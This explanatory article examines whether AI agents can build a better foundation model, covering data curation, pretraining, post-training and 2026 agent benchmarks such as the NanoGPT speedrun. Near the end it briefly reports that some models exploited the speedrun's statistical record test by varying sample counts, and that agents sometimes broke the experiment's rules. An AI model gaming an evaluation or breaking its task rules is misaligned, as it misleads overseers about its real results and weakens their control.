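# Can AI systems build a better foundation model by themselves? A proposed test for AGI

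## The proposed test and how a foundation model is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. People disagree about how close current systems are to AGI, and almost as much about what would count as evidence. One proposed test is whether an AI system can build a better foundation model, which is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. Under this proposal, AGI is not a serious question until an AI system can assemble the data for a foundation model, design it, train it, fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer) and beat state-of-the-art results with it.

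The test has no identifiable author and no fixed wording. It appears in informal arguments about AI, many of them on internet forums, where people have debated whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 could build its own successor.

The test is a condition for taking AGI seriously, which is weaker than a definition. Someone who accepts it can still deny that a system that passes is AGI, since the system might be excellent at machine learning but very bad at running a school. They must hold, however, that talk of AGI is premature as long as every system fails. That is a strong claim, because almost no human could pass alone. The test is attractive because the task is long and varied, and ends in a comparison with other models that outsiders can check. A system that passed might also go on to build a system that is better at building models, which is why the test comes up in arguments about recursive self-improvement,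 in which each AI system helps make a more capable one.

### The stages of building a model

Most developers publish little about how they build their models, so the clearest picture comes from a few teams that release nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The two accounts differ in many details but agree on the order of the work.

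Developers first combine web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text in chosen proportions to make a training mix, whose size they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Ettinger and colleagues cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. They had to remove duplicates across the whole pool, convert academic PDFs to plain text and decide which documents were good enough to repeat. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which are tokens of text that models wrote or rewrote. Much of the work is excluding material. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the sources used in each phase of training, along with sources that the team catalogued but did not use.

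The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how each layer combines information from different parts of a text. Designers start from earlier models and the hardware they have, and produce a specification that a computer can fill with random weights. Usually little of the design is new. For three of its six models, for example, the K2 Team took the depth, width and attention settings of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and designed a few new components itself.

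Pretraining uses the data mix to turn the random weights into a base model. The model predicts the next token, training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. The base model has most of the knowledge the finished model will have. It can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at this stage, and the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion.

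Pretraining uses most of the compute, so nobody can try out the options at full size. The K2 Team fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights) across models of different sizes, and chose its data mix using predicted benchmark scores for the full-scale model. Ettinger and colleagues found that small trial models often score no better than chance on the benchmarks that matter later. They therefore pooled scores over groups of similar tasks, devised substitute measures on which small models do differ, and enlarged or dropped the noisiest benchmarks. An AI system that attempts the test must also choose a design from noisy, small-scale evidence and then commit most of its budget to it.

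Mid-training continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller, more select body of text. The result is still a base model, but one that is better at mathematics, code and long documents. For the larger Olmo model, the team merged two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, then trained on another 100 billion to extend the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). *K2-Horizon* describes mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens in four steps, during which the context window grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The team added records of agents at work as soon as it began to lengthen the window. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write and run code, read the results and continue.

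Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. The textbook sequence, described in RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, begins with instruction tuning on example conversations. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers based on human preferences, and use its scores to improve the first. Neither of the two open teams followed this sequence closely. Ettinger and colleagues trained on worked examples, then directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, largely on tasks with answers that a program can check. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention), using a verifier to score each attempt. It merged them into one model in a few minutes, then trained that model on demonstrations.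 If the test required RLHF literally, an AI system would have to perform a step that these human teams changed or replaced, so it seems fairer to read "RLHF" in the test as post-training in general.

Throughout development, developers evaluate versions of the model and use the scores to decide what to change next. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found, among other gaps, that the model performed poorly with unfamiliar harnesses, the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions. The final round of demonstrations was meant to repair such gaps. Long training on extended tasks made some of the smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short stage that trained them against examples of their own loops. The recipe for mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics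 and coding. A written recipe does not cover this kind of work, which would be the hardest part for a system working alone to copy from a paper.

### People, time and money

The paper by Ettinger and colleagues lists 67 authors and marks 30 of them as core contributors. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, the Nvidia chips on which many such models run. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage together took about 47 of those days, including crashes and restarts, and post-training took about nine. At $2 per chip per hour, the cost comes to $2.75 million.

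The figure measures only how long the team needed to carry out a recipe it had already settled on, excluding substantial changes and new research ideas along the way. It also excludes the months of data work and trial runs that produced the recipe, and the development of Olmo 2, the earlier model on which the team built. Figures for other models are hard to compare for the same reason. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts development time as disclosed only if the developer gives both the elapsed time and the hardware hours.

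Coordination is part of building a foundation model, though the wording of the test does not mention it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists eleven contributors under mentorship, advising, programme management and strategy, and another five under technical leadership across the different strands of work. The RLHF Book gives the usual scale as tens to hundreds of technical staff and millions of dollars in data and compute costs.

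Training a model from random weights can cost far less than that. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from start to finish, including post-training, for about 20,000 GPU-hours each, or roughly $35,000 per model at the paper's assumed price. Olmo 3's 56 days work out to about 1.4 million GPU-hours, some seventy times as much. The cheaper runs closely followed an existing recipe and were meant to study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, not to set a record. So the test is expensive because the new model has to beat other models, and the cost depends on which ones.

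### What the wording leaves open

"State of the art" can mean three different baselines. The easiest to beat is a recipe designed by people and run on the same budget. A harder one is the best existing model of the same size. The hardest is the best model of any kind, because companies spend far more than $2.75 million on such models.

Developers use the phrase in the middle sense, often with a further restriction. Ettinger and colleagues call their models state-of-the-art among fully open models, meaning those with public data and code as well as public weights. Their results are mixed against models with only public weights. The updated 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scores 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Qwen3 of the same size. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Olmo scores 57.5 and Qwen3 scores 67.3. The K2 Team compares its largest model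 with four open-weight models from around the same time. The K2 model ranks first or second on most tests of coding and agent work, and the team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the main gap. Anyone applying the test has to choose the comparison models and benchmarks in advance, because otherwise almost any decent model will be the best at something.

People who discuss the test usually also assume that the system works autonomously and starts from scratch. Autonomy cannot sensibly rule out every human contribution, since human researchers also get their goals and budgets from someone else and do not build their own data centres. RLHF needs human feedback by definition. A person who marks the better of two answers supplies data, much as the author of a web page does, whereas a person who suggests a fix for a failing run is doing part of the work being tested. On a strict reading,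 the system would have to find and pay the raters, negotiate for data and rent its chips itself. Even on a loose reading, someone has to give an AI system a large cluster before it can pass, so the absence of a pass is weaker evidence of inability than a failed attempt.

"From scratch" means at a minimum that training starts from random weights rather than from a model someone else has trained. A strict reading would also forbid published code and designs and any text written by other models. That would disqualify human teams too. *K2-Horizon*, for example, would fail because it used borrowed settings and trillions of synthetic tokens. A rule against only model-written text is easier to justify, because text from a stronger model can give a new model abilities that the new model's builder did nothing to produce.

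| Wording | Loose reading | Middle reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beat the state of the art" | Beat a human-built recipe on the same budget | Beat the best model of the same size | Beat the best model of any kind |
| "Autonomously" | People set the goal, supply compute, license data and give feedback; the system does the rest | People set the goal and supply compute and licensed data; the system arranges the feedback | People set the goal only |
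| "From scratch" | Random weights; published code and model-written text allowed | Random weights; published code allowed, model-written text not | Random weights; neither allowed |

A system can be strong on one row and weak on another. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that ran the whole post-training loop without human involvement, over four rounds and several weeks. It proposed changes to data and recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model it produced scored 0.86 on held-out questions, against 0.87 for the top human entry on the public leaderboard of an Nvidia reasoning contest. The system had considerable autonomy and came close to beating human recipes, but it started with a finished Nvidia model of 30 billion parameters, so the result is not from scratch by any definition. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter,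 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that within two years models will be able to pick an open-weight model and improve it for a given purpose by themselves.

In the opposite case, someone who read "state of the art" loosely enough could count a small result as a pass. Banaxi-Tech, a hobbyist developer who posts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a link to an existing architecture and told it to write training code, start a run and monitor it. The new model beat one of the developer's own earlier models, which, judging by its name, has only nine million parameters. The evidence is an informal post, so it is weak.

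## Collecting and selecting training data

An AI system needs training data before it can build a foundation model. Human teams already leave parts of collecting and selecting this data to language models. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents can take over more of this work, mainly choosing what to train on.

### From web pages to a training mix

Most raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. Developers then give extra weight to trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In *CuraWeb* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues counted how many documents remained after each step of a pipeline they ran at the Chinese company Meituan. They started with 184.9 billion documents from crawls between 2013 and 2024.

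A program extracts the main text of each page, dropping headers, footers and adverts. A small classifier then keeps only the English pages. Deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion documents, and then blocking spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion.

Quality filtering began with simple rules, such as a minimum share of letters. The usual thresholds discard many pages of mathematics, because formulas contain few letters. Li and colleagues tested each rule on samples, dropped five and loosened three. Their version kept 34.2 billion documents, compared with 12.7 billion under the standard rules. A model then scored these documents for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. The team deleted those that fell short on any of the four, which left 23.2 billion.

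After that, removing near-copies cut the most documents. The team first searched for overlapping runs of words and reduced the pool to 8.0 billion documents. It then compared documents by meaning and found pages built from the same template, such as salary calculators that differ only in the state. Removing these left 6.4 billion documents, from which the team drew a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

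Developers also have to remove test questions from the training data, since a benchmark score means little if the model has trained on the answers. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rejected any entry that shared 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test item. A check like this can miss a paraphrased question.

Developers usually use small trial models to set the data mixture. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used one standard method as a baseline in *AutoData*. They trained small models on 128 random mixes of 24 topics, fitted a function that predicts a model's error from the topic proportions, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted error. Finally, developers add synthetic text.

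Language models already write that synthetic text and do much of the grading. In the Meituan pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted over a million pages to produce a list of topics, then graded 500,000 documents for topic and quality. A much smaller model learned to imitate those grades and then graded the rest. Models can also guide the crawling. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crawler called Craw4LLM that scores links before fetching them. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages.

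People still chose the quality criteria, set the thresholds and inspected samples to see what had gone wrong. The same survey treats a pipeline that a model designs from end to end as a future possibility.

### Choosing from a ready corpus

Meng, Srikanth and colleagues had agents design programs to select about 14 million of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a corpus that Nvidia had already cleaned and weighted. The programs used features such as a document's length, its repetitiveness and how well a small reference model could predict it. The harness trained models of 125 million parameters on a sample of the selected documents and returned the score, and the agent tried again, up to 200 times per search. One of the winning programs drew a third of its documents at random for breadth. It split the other candidates into groups of three and usually kept the highest-scoring document in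 each. Predictability raised a document's score only if the text was also varied, to avoid favoring boilerplate.

The team tested two winning programs on larger models, one from a search for low prediction error and one from a search for high benchmark scores. At four model sizes up to 897 million parameters, the better program had a lower prediction error than every human-designed method. At 1.3 billion parameters, neither program beat a random draw from ClimbMix.

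The gains were tiny even where they were statistically significant. At 897 million parameters, the better program reached 0.7334 bits per byte (lower is better), against 0.7346 for the random draw, and the other program was already slightly worse than random. None of the gains on downstream benchmarks was significant. The human-designed filters did worse than random at every size, probably because Nvidia had already removed most of the text they are meant to remove. Beating those filters on this corpus is therefore weak evidence that an agent could match a team working from raw pages.

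*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest, in which agents selected data for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples. The model averaged 28.8 on eight benchmarks before fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on all the examples. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, and the best published selection method scored 33.3. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 33.7 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex scored 33.3 with GPT-5.4. Each agent's result is the best of its ten attempts on the same benchmarks that guided it, so Claude Code's lead of 0.4 points over the published method is not firm evidence that it selects data better.

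The agents ran the loop reliably but tried a narrow range of ideas. In the one session that Kang and colleagues describe in full, eight of ten attempts only adjusted an earlier idea, mostly by changing how many examples came from each source. Giving the agent research papers did not fix this, but requiring it to cite, implement and adapt a published method at every attempt helped. The resulting selection beat the published methods with a tenth of their data.

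### Building a fine-tuning set

Selecting from a fixed pool is easier than working out what a model lacks and finding or making data to fix it. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task with a 35-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. An agent studied the model's failures, submitted training examples, received a score for the trained model and revised its data. Each run had a nominal budget of 16 hours and $500 for training. The harness fixed the training method, and Claude Opus 4.8 generated the worked solutions for every agent tested.

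| Benchmark (% solved) | Base model | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
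| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Twenty of the 24 runs beat the base model. Many of the large gains are on agent tasks, where a base model starts very low because it has had little training in following instructions and using tools. On GPQA, where the base model already scored 61%, two of the four agents made it worse. Each agent had only one run per benchmark, and the agents chose their final model using the same tasks that produced the official score, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

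In 14 of the 24 runs, a later dataset beat the agent's first valid one. In the other ten, feedback never led to an improvement on the first attempt, which is evidence that agents learn unreliably from their results. Meng, Du and colleagues instead stress that 18 of the 23 runs that continued past their best score finished below it. This is weaker evidence, because no run can finish above its own best and any search that tries variants will often end on a poor one.

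Wang and colleagues broadened the task in ParetoRSI-Gym, released in October 2026. Each agent had to improve one model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once, using datasets it found on Hugging Face. A run lasted five rounds, each with at most 15 million tokens and 40,000 entries. After each round the agent saw scores on practice benchmarks, but the reported results came from questions it never saw. Under one published set of instructions, the agent had about 30 minutes and $3 of model use per round.

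Claude Code with Opus 5 gained an average of 2.3 points across three base models and five domains, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and CheetahClaw, an open-source harness running DeepSeek V4 Flash, lost 0.3. These figures are for the round with the best practice score. Across all three agents, scores rose by 4.3 points in medicine and 3.2 in code, but usually fell in mathematics. In a separate comparison, an agent searched for data as usual, but a person chose which entries to train on.

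| Base model and data | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, start | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 |
| Strongest agent (Claude Code) | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 |
| Human-supervised | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B, start | 38.9 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 17.6 | 26.7 |
| Strongest agent (Claude Code) | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 39.3 |
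| Human-supervised | 65.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 20.0 | 50.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, start | 71.1 | 22.7 | 32.4 | 18.3 | 48.0 |
| Strongest agent (Codex) | 69.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| Human-supervised | 68.0 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 48.9 |

On a simple average of the five domains, human supervision scored 6.9 points higher than the strongest agent on Ministral, 1.0 higher on Olmo and 0.3 lower on Qwen. Most of the advantage came from mathematics, and science scores fell with human supervision on two of the three models. The agent's gain of nearly 15 points in medicine on Ministral is partly an artefact, because the base model often failed to end its answer with an option letter and training on the new data corrected this.

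Later rounds often made the models worse. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and base model, the best practice score came before the final round. Of the 35 domain scores in those seven pairings, 24 were lower after the final round than after the best one. On Ministral, Claude Code's third round produced a model at least as good as the original in every domain, but the gain in mathematics disappeared over the next two rounds.

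In one run, Claude Code damaged Olmo's mathematical ability by training it on short solutions, which the agent chose because more of them fit within the token limit. Olmo had been getting its answers right by reasoning at length, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent restarted from the original model with long solutions, and the score recovered. Reading some examples might have helped, but in 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent did not open any full entries before finalizing its selection.

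### Writing new tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested whether agents can write new training tasks. An agent saw an existing task and six records of a target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempting it. It then had 45 minutes to write a new task, complete with a working environment and a program to check the answer. The new task had to be valid and original, provoke similar behaviour, and be solvable by the target model in one to four of six attempts. (A model learns little from tasks it always solves or never solves.)

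Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest with 0.184 out of 1, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks had the wrong difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only agent writing tasks for itself, judged difficulty best but scored lowest, because most of its suitably difficult tasks had a disqualifying defect. Giving the strongest agent four times as long raised its score substantially but barely changed the cost of each usable task. Current agents can therefore write usable tasks, but only by discarding most of what they write.

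### What people still supply

In all of these tests, the agent starts from material that other people gathered, whether a fixed corpus, a set of example repositories or a website full of ready datasets. The tests also use little data. A full round of ParetoRSI-Gym uses 15 million tokens, while the pretraining mix for Olmo 3 was about 400,000 times larger. No agent had to keep a crawler running, recover text from badly formatted pages, or choose a filter that it could apply only once at full scale. These tests also do not cover mid-training, although Singularity-Bench, a wider benchmark of model development, has a task for it.

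Some of the remaining work is commercial or legal. An agent can find a publisher's archive, compare prices and draft a licence request, but a person or company has to sign the contract, pay and answer for any breach. The same applies to contracts with data vendors. Luo and colleagues describe a trade in which customers commission, inspect and pay for training tasks one at a time, and experts either write the tasks or maintain the pipeline that generates them. An expert also has to define a correct result. Collecting preference data also requires paid raters. The need for licences counts against the system only on the strict reading of "autonomously". On that reading, an agent would need legal and financial powers that no data benchmark has given one.

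### Data written by earlier models

Finally, people contribute indirectly through the existing models used to prepare training data. In RSIBench-Data, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the worked solutions, even for agents that ran on GPT-5.6. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the datasets Claude Code chose most often included economics lessons generated by GPT-4. A critic can fairly object that a model trained on such text is not "from scratch", since it inherits the earlier models' abilities and depends on the human writing and ratings used to train them. Banning model-written text would not fully meet this objection, because earlier models can also help select human-written text. In the Meituan pipeline, GPT-4o's grades helped determine which human-written pages the new models were trained on.

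The best reply is that the test compares builders, and human builders also use models to write and grade data. If an agent and a human team can use the same models, any difference in the results comes from how each used them. Copying also helps less as the performance target gets higher. A small model can beat others of its size by imitating a larger one, but beating the larger one requires more than imitation, such as a way to check its answers and keep only the correct ones.

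This reply works only if both sides have equal access to teacher models. If the agent had a stronger teacher than the human team, it could win without building anything better. The test's organisers could give both sides the same list of permitted teachers, or limit the agent to its own underlying model.

Meng, Du and colleagues ran one experiment close to that stricter version, in which Kimi K2.6 tried to improve a copy of itself, although Opus 4.8 was still available to write solutions. The unmodified model solved 33% of a set of software tasks. The agent's first scored attempt solved 8%, because a conversion error had dropped the tool results from the training examples. Better data later raised the score to 21%, and training on ten of Kimi's own successful runs gave 16%. None of the agent's datasets beat the 22% scored by a control, which was trained on one tiny example designed to change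 almost nothing. Since the control left the model nearly intact, part of the gap to 33% may come from noise or from how the harness ran the adapted models.

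## Designing and pretraining a model from scratch

In the data experiments above, people wrote the training program and the agents changed only the training data. An AI system that builds a model from scratch also has to design the network and decide how to train it. Agents have become good at improving training programs that already work, at least for very small models. There is much less evidence that they can invent new designs.

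### The main decisions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a block of weights that processes each token separately. The architecture determines the number of parameters, N, and the designer separately chooses the number of training tokens, D.

These two numbers largely determine the cost. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the standard estimate is

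C ≈ 6ND

To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token, ignoring the part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same estimate, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 9,000 times as much.

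With a fixed compute budget, developers must trade model size against the amount of training text. The same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP could train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 500 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Performance suffers if the model is too large to be trained on enough text within the budget, or too small to gain much from more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best balance was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so a budget 100 times larger should go towards a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. Developers often choose a smaller model and train it on more text than this ratio suggests, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

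The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. Most developers use a version of Adam, which sets the size of each weight's update separately. Many of the experiments below build on Muon, a newer optimizer that computes the update for a whole matrix of weights together. This update is usually much larger in some directions than in others, and Muon evens out the sizes by applying a short polynomial formula several times.

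The learning rate also needs a schedule, and it usually stays high for much of training and falls towards the end. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns too little from the budget. Lower numerical precision (16 or 8 bits per number instead of 32) lets the chips compute faster but adds rounding errors. Finally, the designer has to spread the work over many chips, either by giving each chip a copy of the model and different text or by dividing the model among them. The chips have to exchange results, and a poor division leaves them waiting for one another.

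### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best evidence on agents and pretraining comes from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants edit a program that trains a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They try to reach a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 on unseen text as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Those contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

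In 2025, agents struggled to repeat this progress even when researchers told them what to do. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the program behind one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 such steps. They scored each attempt by the share of the human speed-up that it recovered:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

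If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that reached nine minutes scored 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 46%, after receiving pseudocode, a description in words and a short paper about each change. One record depended on a software library that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data, and giving them its documentation slightly lowered their scores.

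Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own earlier programs instead of the human ones. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. This was a worse sign than the average scores, because building a model involves long chains of such changes. But the four models they tested all date from the first half of 2025, and later agents have done much better.

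### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent improve a training script without supervision. The agent edits one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It trains the model for five minutes, measures the prediction error on unseen text, keeps the edit only if the error has fallen, and then tries another. The agent may not change the data preparation or the evaluation, so it cannot lower the error by altering the measurement. The time limit also creates a trade-off between model size (N) and the amount of training data (D), because a larger model gets through less text in five minutes.

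Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes to a model of depth 12 and found about 20 that helped. The gains added up and carried over to a model of depth 24. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* says nanochat took about three hours when it first passed GPT-2, so earlier changes had saved more time than the agent did.

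Some of the changes corrected mistakes. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention step and a set of weights that lacked regularization, a standard safeguard against overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy had tuned the code by hand for months and had missed adjustments that depend on one another. For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The time fell to 1.65 hours, partly because of architecture changes the agent found there.

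Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automatic search methods that companies such as Google have used for years. Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI* reports his reply that the older systems could not write code, learn from earlier experiments or look for ideas on the internet. He is right about the missing scaling factor, since a search over preset options finds only what someone has listed. But most of the gains came from tuning. About 97% of the attempts failed, so the method depends on trials that take minutes. Karpathy doubts that the gains will extend to work that is harder to measure.

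### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic reports far larger speed-ups on an internal task in which a model must make the training code for a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, notes that Anthropic's test of this kind runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), not on the graphics chips that developers use for real models.

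The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up in eleven months is strong evidence that Anthropic's models improved at this task, although the figures are the company's own. This does not mean Mythos Preview is thirteen times as good as an expert, because the human figure covers at most a day's work. The speedrun contestants, who had nearly two years, reached a 31-fold speed-up on a different program. The size of a speed-up also depends on how much waste the original code contains. Karpathy's agent saved only 11%, partly because he had already removed much of the waste.

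### Agents and the optimizer

Another track of the NanoGPT speedrun fixes the model and the data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights, the schedules and related settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave this task to two agents for two weeks and described the results in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips for about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

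The agents were not fully autonomous. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. In its first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for directions, against its instructions. Codex kept working but sometimes tried variants of the same settings for hours.

The agents also had internet access. A critic on X, whose posts Trendshift collected, called the results misleading because nearly all the improvements came from human records and from proposals people had posted on GitHub. Prime Intellect's own account largely supports this. The company reports that the agents needed new human records to keep improving, and that one important method, Contra-Muon, came from a public proposal that Claude Code read only after a restart.

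In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access, with 153 runs across 18 models. Agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. People had meanwhile lowered the record to 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds and beat a threshold slightly stricter than 3.28. In earlier runs, some models had exploited the statistical test by varying the number of samples. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model, including these:

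| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap to human record closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

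Fable 5's result is impressive because it closed most of the gap without seeing the human solutions, though it may have learned some of the underlying methods from papers in its training data. Its lead over Opus 5 is less certain than the table suggests. Fable's run lasted three times as long, and after 24 hours the two were only 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. For most models, Prime Intellect also started several runs and continued only the most promising. In May, GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps with access to the human records. Without them it stopped at 3,234, but it also had far less time, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the records helped.

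Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. Random variation between training runs can hide a small gain. The instructions slightly overstated this noise, and in about 60 of some 100 runs the agent measured it itself. In 42 of them, the agent also found that results vary a little even with the same seed. They vary much less than they do between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences without using more compute.

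Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one bad run, and sometimes mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Stronger models retried failed ideas when the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Kimi K3 recalculated the coefficients of Muon's polynomial so that it evened out the update almost perfectly in a simulation, but dropped the idea when the loss in actual training was slightly higher. Most of these careful research habits were missing in May, when the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any.

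The work may not be cheap. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% improvement on the timed track of the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The May runs, which finished 2% ahead of the human record, would have cost about $28,000 in compute at the $2 per chip-hour used in the Olmo 3 estimate. The comparison is crude because the two tracks measure different things and human contestants also use compute.

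### Tuning and invention

Being good at tuning might be enough to win a speedrun. METR sorted the 77 records on the timed track by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly give the total speedup of 31 times. Most of the human progress therefore came from recognising and combining what other people had already found.

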